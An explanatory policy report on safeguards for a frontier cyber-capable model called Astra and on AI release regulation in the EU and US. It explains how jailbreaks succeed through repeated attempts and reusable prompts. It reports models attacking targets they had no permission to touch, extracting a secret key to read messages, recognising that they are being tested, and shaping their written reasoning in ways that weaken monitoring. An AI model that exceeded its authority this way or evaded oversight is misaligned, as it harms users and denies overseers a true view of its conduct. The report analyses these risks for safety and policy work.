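Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cybersecurity jailbreak prompts (95% confidence interval 88.4% to 94.4%), compared with 59.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the most quoted figure about Astra's safeguards. OpenAI tested the models without classifiers or account monitoring, so the figure measures only the model's own refusals, which are one of several safeguards.

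The comparison somewhat favors Astra. OpenAI had other models write the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so GPT-5.6 Sol was bound to do badly. Astra had also trained against some of the same attackers. To check that Astra had learned more than how to resist those attackers, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of the training.

A refusal rate of 91.5% means that 8.5% of the prompts worked. If every attempt had that chance of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − 0.915ⁿ:

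| Attempts | Chance of at least one success, Astra | Chance of at least one success, GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5% | 41% |
| 5 | 36% | 93% |
| 10 | 59% | 99.5% |
| 26 | 90% | Almost 100% |

On this assumption, the better training raises the number of attempts needed for a 90% chance of success from 5 to 26. A person could make 26 attempts in an afternoon, and a program could make them in minutes.

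Real attempts aren't independent. The 91.5% is an average over many prompts, and it could mean that about one prompt in twelve works every time while the others never do. Repeating a failed prompt would then be useless, but anyone who found a working one could reuse and share it. OpenAI also ran a test closer to this situation, in which an attacker adapts to the model's answers over several turns. The model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any attempt. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too, but any model is less likely to pass as the attacker gets more attempts.

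A serious attack also requires many answers from the model. The defender has the advantage if the attacker must get past the refusals again for each answer, but a jailbreak that works for the whole job shifts the advantage to the attacker. OpenAI's threat model therefore prioritises reusable jailbreaks. It also covers attackers who split a job across several sessions, accounts or products.

### What the other layers have to supply

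The other safeguards have to penalize failed attempts and catch the harmful answers that the model does give. Suppose again that each attempt has an 8.5% chance of success. If each failure carries a 10% chance of a ban, about 48% of persistent attackers succeed before they lose their account. If the chance of a ban is 50%, about 16% do. But even at the 50% rate, an attacker who can open five accounts in turn has about a 57% chance of success, so bans achieve little unless new accounts are hard to get.

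OpenAI uses two classifiers in sequence to catch harmful answers. The first is fast and picks out conversations about cybersecurity or biology, partly from the model's internal activity. A slower model then reasons about the conversation and can block the answer. In higher-risk uses, the system can also pause an answer partway through to check it. For the public, the classifiers block large-scale searches for security flaws and attacks that chain several flaws together, even where the model itself might have helped. OpenAI reports that the slower classifier performs about as well as the one it used with GPT-5.5, so it has not improved in step with the model's cyber capability.

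OpenAI also scores accounts for risk. If an account looks suspicious, the company can ban the user or switch the account to a stricter setting, in which Astra refuses most requests that could serve either attack or defence. The stricter setting helps against attackers who keep retrying, because their earlier failures make later attempts harder, but only if monitoring detects those failures.

Tests of all these layers together are better evidence than the 91.5%. OpenAI's automated attackers could read Astra's private reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules, which outsiders cannot. One part of this testing used an estimated 200,000 hours of processor time. Known jailbreaks no longer produced a working attack on ExploitBench, but the automated attackers found new ones that got Astra to help with attacks. OpenAI says it has addressed these. Four private firms also looked for jailbreaks,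 and none found one that unlocked forbidden behaviour without reducing the model's skill.

OpenAI does not say how many hours the four firms spent. A safety case like that of Clymer and colleagues would need that number.

Restricted access is the last layer, and it has the clearest cost. Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would get Astra's most advanced cyber abilities at first. OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders, called Daybreak, has a tier named Daybreak Blue, and the company measured how often Astra completed defensive tasks with and without it:

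| Task | Standard access | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Write a demonstration attack to check that a flaw is real | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulate an attacker in an authorised exercise | 7.4% | 76.9% |

People without Blue access can therefore hardly use Astra to confirm that a flaw is exploitable, a check many security teams use to decide what to repair first. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would stop agencies and businesses from doing some legitimate repairs. The same difference in access would make a stolen Blue account valuable. OpenAI requires individual members to turn on extra account security, and Blue does not unlock everything. Even with Blue access, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of arbitrary cyber requests.

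### The rule that called for a halt

In April 2025, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards for a Critical model, but it never stopped all work on Astra. Its safety and security leaders nevertheless told reporters on 1 September that the company had followed its procedure. Whether it did depends on which safeguards it specified, when it specified them, and who checked.

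OpenAI first specified its safeguards on 7 August, along with its first warning. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) listed isolated test environments, limits on network and tool access, encryption and other protection for the weights, and monitoring of everything Astra did with tools. On 18 August, OpenAI added that it now required stronger isolation for any program a model had written, and a network arranged so that one compromised service would not give access to the internet. If monitoring indicated a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. By the release, OpenAI also required Astra models to pass behavioural tests before employees could use them, followed by a period of restricted use.

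On a lenient reading, OpenAI satisfied the rule. It wrote down its controls on the day it announced the possible rating, paused whatever did not meet them and let the rest continue. The duty to halt may also have begun only when OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September, and the controls were in place by then.

On a stricter reading, OpenAI did not follow its own framework. The company says it treats a model as having crossed a threshold when it cannot rule this out, so its duty to halt development began in early August. Eleven days later, it wrote that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements over the preceding weeks, while some training of Astra went on. By this reading, OpenAI was still working out the standard when it should already have halted development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would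 "slow down" development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required, but the framework uses the word "halt".

OpenAI had a good reason not to stop everything, because staff could not test Astra's safeguards without running Astra. The company also moved its safety and alignment work into the new environments first. A sensible rule would allow for such work, but OpenAI's rule made no exception for it, although the company had 16 months to add one or to specify the Critical standard in advance.

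OpenAI did most of the checking itself. Its Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation based on a confidential Safeguards Report, and the company's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient. Outside organisations tested parts of the case. Irregular measured the model's capability, four firms attacked the safeguards, and the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, examined the model's behaviour. Apollo had three days, and the UK institute ran out of time for some of its planned tests of how well monitors can follow Astra's actions. None of these organisations is reported to have approved the standard for sufficient safeguards, and OpenAI does not appear to have published that standard as a separate document that outsiders could compare with the release.

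OpenAI justified going ahead by saying that the safeguards together "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It cited better refusals, better behaviour, wider monitoring and limits on access, but did not estimate the remaining risk. The rule changed how OpenAI worked in August, but OpenAI still decided how detailed the specification had to be and when the halt could end.

### A worst case with no malicious user

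The earlier release decisions in this report mostly depended on what a malicious person could do with a model. For Astra, OpenAI identified a second route to severe harm, in which the model might carry out an attack that nobody had asked for. The Hugging Face break-in had made this risk hard to dismiss. No user had asked the agents to attack the company, so refusing malicious requests or closing malicious users' accounts would not have prevented it.

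Most safeguards against misuse do nothing about this route. Vetting customers doesn't prevent it, because the customer may be entirely honest. The danger also exists before release, when the model runs on the developer's own machines. The illustrative formula from the start of the report doesn't apply here, because it begins with the number of people who attempt misuse. This risk depends instead on how many tasks the model performs and how often it exceeds its authority while doing them.

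OpenAI therefore made Astra's behaviour part of the case for release. Its best-known test, which grew out of the break-in, used the hardest tasks from ExploitGym and added an easier target in the surrounding infrastructure that the model had no permission to attack. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned task honestly in 1.3% of runs. When OpenAI reran an updated version of the test later in September, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted the forbidden attack in 59.6% of runs and Astra in none.

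According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute found the opposite ranking in a fully simulated test with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off. Astra completed an unrequested attack on outside software projects in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Part of the difference may come from skill. A test that counts completed attacks measures a model's ability to finish an attack as well as its willingness to start one, and Astra is much better at hacking. The situations also differed. In the UK test, internet access appeared to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts at the task had failed, so the model had to infer that outside targets were off limits.

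The system card, which came out before The Next Web's report, gives a lower count for the same kind of test and shows how much the wording of the instructions matters. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When they ruled it out more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. A clear instruction is therefore an easy and effective safeguard, but it covers only the limits that somebody thought to write down. Astra often asked the user for permission first, but in 27% of cases it went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

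Astra also often considered whether the environment was a simulation, and sometimes correctly spotted errors in it. If it attacked only because it had identified the environment as simulated, the UK result would be much weaker evidence about real use. However, the institute points out that models from other companies had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they exceeded their authority. The same doubt applies to the reassuring results. Apollo found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. Apollo therefore warned that the low counts of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way.

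A less artificial test supports OpenAI's claim of progress. The company replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with each model and had a monitor look for actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to. The monitor flagged Astra 34 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times. In one case, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a secret key from a running service and used the key to read messages. Astra's rate is low, at about 0.06%, but it would still produce about 630 such actions in a million tasks. OpenAI cautions that its employees' tasks differ from the public's, so these figures are only a rough guide to public use.

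OpenAI extended a version of its internal monitoring to customers to catch harmful behavior that Astra's training does not prevent. The monitor reads Astra's reasoning and actions and can pause or end a task. It runs while Astra works, so harm can occur before it intervenes. When outside software uses certain types of connection, the monitor can raise an alert but cannot stop the task automatically.

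This second layer also became less reliable as the first improved. Astra can do more without writing down its reasoning. The UK institute estimated that, with no written reasoning, it could solve mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with under 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is also better at controlling what it does write. In reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, it followed instructions about the form or content of its thoughts 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one set of tests, monitors that could also see Astra's actions still caught nearly all the sabotage OpenAI told it to attempt. However, the system used in practice sometimes failed to give such cases the top priority, which alerts the security team.

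OpenAI released the model anyway because it regards good behaviour as the main protection and monitoring as an extra one. That argument is partly circular, because the company's confidence in Astra's behaviour comes from tests that Astra can often recognise, and the model's reasoning, one of the main ways to check why it behaved as it did, has become less informative. OpenAI writes that it will not accept a further decline in monitoring beyond a limit unless it finds new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations, but it has not said what the limit is.

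### One successor shelved, another released to a few

Before the end of September, OpenAI had shelved its planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the second of these worst cases. Internal tests had raised concerns about deception and about whether the model would reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

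Classifiers and vetting might have kept GPT-6.1 Astra from malicious customers, as they did GPT-6 Astra, but they would not have kept an honest customer's agent within its instructions. OpenAI applied the same criterion to both models and reached different decisions, which is some evidence that the criterion is more than a formality. Its strictness is harder to tell, because GPT-6 Astra also sometimes exceeded its authority in OpenAI's tests, and OpenAI has not published how often a model must do so to be unfit for release.

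On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, to a small group of approved customers in Daybreak Red. This tier is above Blue and allows customers to simulate attacks and build tools for them. OpenAI says the model outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks, Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*. The company says it trains its Cyber models to be better at security work and to refuse fewer requests that could help either attackers or defenders.

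OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. They also developed working attacks for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on many servers. That was more than five times as many Linux flaws as in a July study with GPT-5.6 Sol. The Linux attacks could give someone with an ordinary account complete control of a machine. Because researchers took part, the figures don't show what the model would do alone.

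A high refusal rate would be a defect in this model, so the case for releasing it has to rest almost entirely on who the customers are, how well they protect their accounts and how quickly OpenAI would notice misuse. Starting with a few customers was therefore the cautious choice, but Shao reports that OpenAI planned to extend access to every Daybreak Red customer within weeks. That leaves little time to learn from the first group, especially if a careful intruder would try to avoid detection.

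## What the law requires before release: the EU, US states and the proposals of 2026

OpenAI itself decided that the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra were sufficient, and no regulator had to approve the release. Several laws still apply to such decisions, but they differ in what a developer must assess, whether it must test capability separately from safeguards, who checks the work, what the public can read, and whether anyone can block a release.

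### The EU: limits that developers set and a regulator sees

The EU's AI Act binds any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. It sets extra duties for models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations falls into this group. Developers of these models must evaluate them (including with adversarial tests), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties took effect in August 2025.

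A code of practice details the Act's requirements, and the European Commission describes it as a voluntary tool for showing compliance. A company that declines to sign, as Meta did in July 2025, must still meet the same duties in some other way. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), who led the drafting of the code's safety and security chapter, add in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

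Under the chapter, a company that has signed takes each systemic risk through four steps before release:

1. It works out scenarios in which the model could cause the harm.
2. It tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
3. It compares the estimate with criteria it has already written down, leaving a safety margin.
4. It proceeds only if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise it adds safeguards, or restricts or withholds the model, and assesses the risk again.

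The criteria are normally tiers of capability, which must be measurable and include at least one the model has not yet reached. The margin has to allow for the chance that the model may improve after the assessment, that testers may have failed to draw out its full ability, and that attackers may get around the safeguards. The code doesn't specify how large the margin must be, and a small one could disappear quickly. The UK AI Security Institute gained nearly ten percentage points from two weeks of elicitation, and a similar gain would take a model from 42% past a limit of 50%.

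Developers choose the level of risk they find acceptable. The Georgetown University research centre CSET points out that they must fix it beforehand, so they cannot relax it to suit a particular release. A company can still revise its framework between releases if it records how and why. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) calls for government, academia and civil society to help set the thresholds as well as check them. It notes that regulators do not let food and drug manufacturers be the only judges of their products' safety.

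### Testing without safeguards, and who may skip it

The code comes close to requiring developers to assess capability separately from safeguards. Before a release, the developer writes a Model Report for the EU's AI Office. Among other things, the report must compare the risks of the safeguarded model with those of the model when testers have fully drawn out its abilities. It must also explain why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would fail. The developer must include at least five random samples from each relevant test so that the office can see more than scores.

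Safeguards must be robust enough against jailbreaks and further training for the way the developer plans to distribute the model. A developer who releases open weights could therefore hardly rely on refusal training.

The code also provides for outside evaluation before and after release. Once a model is on the market, the developer must give enough independent evaluators free access to its most capable version, that version's written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. The developer normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. METR had weaker terms when it reviewed the gpt-oss tests, because OpenAI had to approve its review before publication.

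The public sees much less than the AI Office does, because companies publish only summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports, and only as far as this helps to assess or reduce the risks.

A developer can skip outside evaluation if it cannot find qualified evaluators despite an early search, or if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The developer must know the reference model well and have good reason to consider it acceptable. The new model must not score higher on relevant benchmarks, and the developer must know of no difference likely to increase the risk. This exemption spares companies from repeating expensive tests after minor updates, and the benchmark condition should prevent them from using it for a series of small improvements. But that condition offers no protection once a model has reached a benchmark's maximum score. GPT-6 Astra scored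 100% on ExploitBench, so a more dangerous successor could not score higher.

Under a separate exemption, a developer does not have to secure a model against theft if an open-weight model is more capable, presumably because a thief could download the better one. Each strong open release therefore reduces the number of closed models that developers must protect.

### What the Commission can do since August 2026

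For the first year, companies had duties under the Act but the Commission could not enforce them. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

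These powers allow the Commission to intervene, but developers do not need its permission to release a model. The lack of a permission requirement matters little for a hosted model, which the developer can switch off within hours. It matters a great deal for open weights, because an order to stop distributing the model would not remove copies people had already downloaded.

### California, New York and Illinois

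A law can require developers to be safe or to disclose what they are doing about safety. California began with the first approach in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required them to be able to shut a model down completely. Critics considered the shutdown requirement technically infeasible and an obstacle to open-source development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

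SB 53, the successor, passed in 2025 without either requirement. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The framework must cover capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors and the security of unreleased weights. When these developers release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessment and any outside involvement in it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

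The only requirement in SB 53 that resembles a safety standard is that companies keep their own promises. A company that promised to release models only if experts could not jailbreak them within 100 hours would break the law by releasing one that they jailbroke in 50, but it could release the same model legally if it had promised only to "consider" such tests. The law therefore gives cautious companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic has written a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this as a sign that companies will write one document to comply with the law and use another for their real decisions. There may be innocent reasons for a separate document, such as the need for precise wording, but readers then have to work out which promises a court could enforce.

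Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment, describes California's SB 53 as a way to avoid both regulating too early, which may lock in poor methods, and regulating too late, which leaves people exposed. The law lets companies design their own precautions and gives public bodies information to verify them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that there is no systematic verification and that enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. The advocacy group was arguing against copying the law nationally, but Ziosi also concludes that California needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate. The two mainly disagree about whether disclosure is a reasonable first step.

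California has since begun to build that capacity. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026), Newsom signed two further laws on 9 September 2026. SB 813 requires a state agency to write criteria for designating independent organisations that can assess AI risks, but does not require developers to hire them. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and sets rules on their independence and record-keeping. From 2029, only registered auditors may carry out the audits it covers.

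New York followed a similar path within a single law, the RAISE Act. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final amendments removed the ban and brought the text close to SB 53. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, much less time than California allows, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. Illinois also modeled its law, SB 315, on SB 53, and OpenAI has cited SB 315 as a model for federal legislation.

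California's fines of up to $1 million per violation are small for the companies concerned. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in less than half an hour. The law may still influence companies through their reputations, because customers, journalists and courts can hold a broken public promise against them.

| | EU code and AI Act | California's SB 53 | NIST's AI 800-1 |
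|---|---|---|---|
| What does the developer assess? | Each systemic risk, with and without mitigations | Catastrophic risks, by its own published method | Misuse risks, through threat profiles |
| Must it test capability apart from safeguards? | In effect yes, for companies that follow the code | The law leaves the method to the developer | NIST recommends it |
| Who checks? | Outside evaluators, with exemptions, and the Commission | No regular check; the attorney general can sue | Nobody |
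| What does it publish? | A summary at most; the AI Office gets the full report | Its framework and a report on each new model | NIST recommends disclosure |
| Can anyone block the release? | Nobody has to approve it, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | The law creates no such power | No |

### Voluntary commitments

AI 800-1, NIST's guidance on misuse, is the source of most of the six questions at the start of this report. NIST issued the second draft in January 2025 and does not appear to have published a final version. The guidance is voluntary, but it could matter in court, because a judge deciding whether a developer took reasonable care may ask what recognised guidance recommended. A draft carries less weight there than a finished standard would.

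President Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, but has no legal force. Less than three weeks earlier, OpenAI had announced that voluntary commitments were no longer adequate (NDTV, *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, welcomed the accord, but InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports his argument that the public is at risk if even one company abandons its commitments.

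In June 2026, the US government used export controls to block the release of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even though the US had no law on blocking releases. It issued the order without publishing criteria or explaining its concern. A law could give the government clearer power over releases and also limit how it uses that power.

### Amodei's proposal: a regulator that can refuse

In June, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block or reverse releases of AI models that failed to meet high safety standards. He compared the models with aircraft, which must pass technical tests before they may fly. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* adds that regulators' powers should not be too broad or heavy-handed. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) described these ideas as going far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

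On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five elements for federal legislation:

1. Developers assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as of releasing it.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties test the most advanced models.
3. Independent evaluators work inside the companies with access like that of employees.
4. A much more capable model has to wait 60 to 90 days before it can help to improve its successors.
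5. Regulators can stop training or deployment if a model's capabilities pass set limits and its safeguards have not kept pace.

The fifth element of Amodei's proposal would turn the reasoning in companies' own policies into a public rule. Anthropic had just paused general releases because its misuse classifiers were not good enough, but it set that standard itself and can decide when the pause ends. Under the proposal, a rival with equally weak classifiers would also have to wait.

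The law would set a minimum, and states could go further. Companies that met every requirement would still be liable for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care. This matters because any list of required tests will have gaps, and a developer that knows of a gap should not be able to use its certificate as a defence.

Some politicians think this is too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would ban AI too powerful for people to control. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable.

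### OpenAI's proposal: no passing a threshold without safeguards

OpenAI has moved towards supporting binding rules in stages. Under its June blueprint, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would test the most capable models, but its role was "not to approve or block deployments", according to the text quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. The blueprint also proposed that federal law replace state laws on the same risks. In September, the company asked Congress for mandatory standards and endorsed four California bills, some of which it had lobbied against. It also backed the outside reviews that a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

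OpenAI's latest proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, came a few hours after Amodei's. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how far superintelligent systems may exceed human abilities. Developers would have a common series of capability thresholds, and each developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before its models passed the next one. The limits could rise as confidence in safety methods grew. InfoCom reports that the criteria for the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing, because OpenAI has found monitoring harder as models improve.

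Both proposals put the burden of proof on the developer. Amodei would give a regulator the power to refuse a release, while OpenAI leaves enforcement open. If developers only have to satisfy themselves, OpenAI's proposal amounts to a version of its Preparedness Framework shared by all developers. If they have to satisfy an outsider, the proposal is close to a licence, which OpenAI opposed in June.

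Perplexity, the measure of text prediction on which OpenAI would base the thresholds, is also a poor measure of dual-use capabilities. Two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in their ability to exploit software, for example because one developer trained its model more on coding tasks or gave it better tools. OpenAI would combine perplexity with other tests, and the decision on whether a model was safe to release would have to depend mostly on those tests.

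### Who gains from the rules

Many critics suspect that the leading companies want rules that smaller rivals can't afford. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, who argues that firms with many lawyers would write the rules and shut others out. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, by contrast, favours regulation and agrees that competition pushes companies to be reckless. But he asks why Amodei should shape the rules when his company, Anthropic, is ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public.

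The cost to small companies depends on whom the law covers. OpenAI proposes applying the rules only to the few developers of the most powerful models and not restricting open models, while SB 53 reserves its main duties for companies with high revenue. A start-up that builds a product on another company's model would then face little cost, but a new company trying to reach the frontier would face the full cost of audits before it had comparable revenue. However, exempting every open model would exclude releases that developers cannot reverse.

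Le Pogam also objects that Amodei discusses at length how to restrain AI but says nothing about how to restrain the officials who could shut it off. This objection is harder to answer, and the June order against Anthropic lends it some support. A law could require the regulator to give written reasons, meet deadlines and accept appeals. These protections would also help small developers that cannot negotiate directly with the White House.

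### Whether China would catch up

Trump has argued for lighter rules, saying that China could close the gap with the US. Amodei wants to protect the American lead by other means, so that American companies can be careful without losing it. He wants to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, end remote access from China to data centres, and take stronger measures against distillation. He estimates that American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker.

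If that is right, a 90-day wait would equal between a quarter and a half of the lead. The lead may be shorter on cyber tasks, where the UK AI Security Institute put leading open models only four to seven months behind closed ones in July. But the wait applies to using a model for research on its successors. If a rule only delayed public release until the misuse safeguards worked, the developer would lose revenue, but its own researchers and vetted defenders could still use the model. The competition argument is therefore stronger against limits on training than against limits on release.

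National rules also have limited reach. An American regulator could delay a model from Anthropic but not the publication of Z.AI's weights in China.

### Tests that are not ready

Any power to block a release needs a test good enough to justify it, and perplexity is not yet good enough. According to InfoCom, OpenAI calculates its perplexity figures with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them, and the measure misses improvements that come from having a model reason step by step. The other candidate tests have the problems described in earlier sections, including saturated benchmarks and models that recognise when they are being tested.

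The risk assessments have a similar weakness. thezvi supports the requirement but doubts that anyone could specify a report that a determined company couldn't easily game, and asks who would decide whether a report was good enough. Embedded evaluators might help because they could compare a report's claims with what employees say, but companies have so far given them less access than promised.

An imperfect test is still usable if the consequence of failing it is proportionate. Suppose a regulator examines 20 models, two of which are too dangerous to release with their present safeguards. Its test catches 90% of dangerous models but also flags 20% of acceptable ones. On average, it would block 1.8 dangerous models and 3.6 acceptable ones, so two out of three blocked models would be acceptable. A permanent ban would be hard to defend at that error rate, but each mistake would do much less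 harm if blocking meant a month's delay for more testing, or release to vetted users first.
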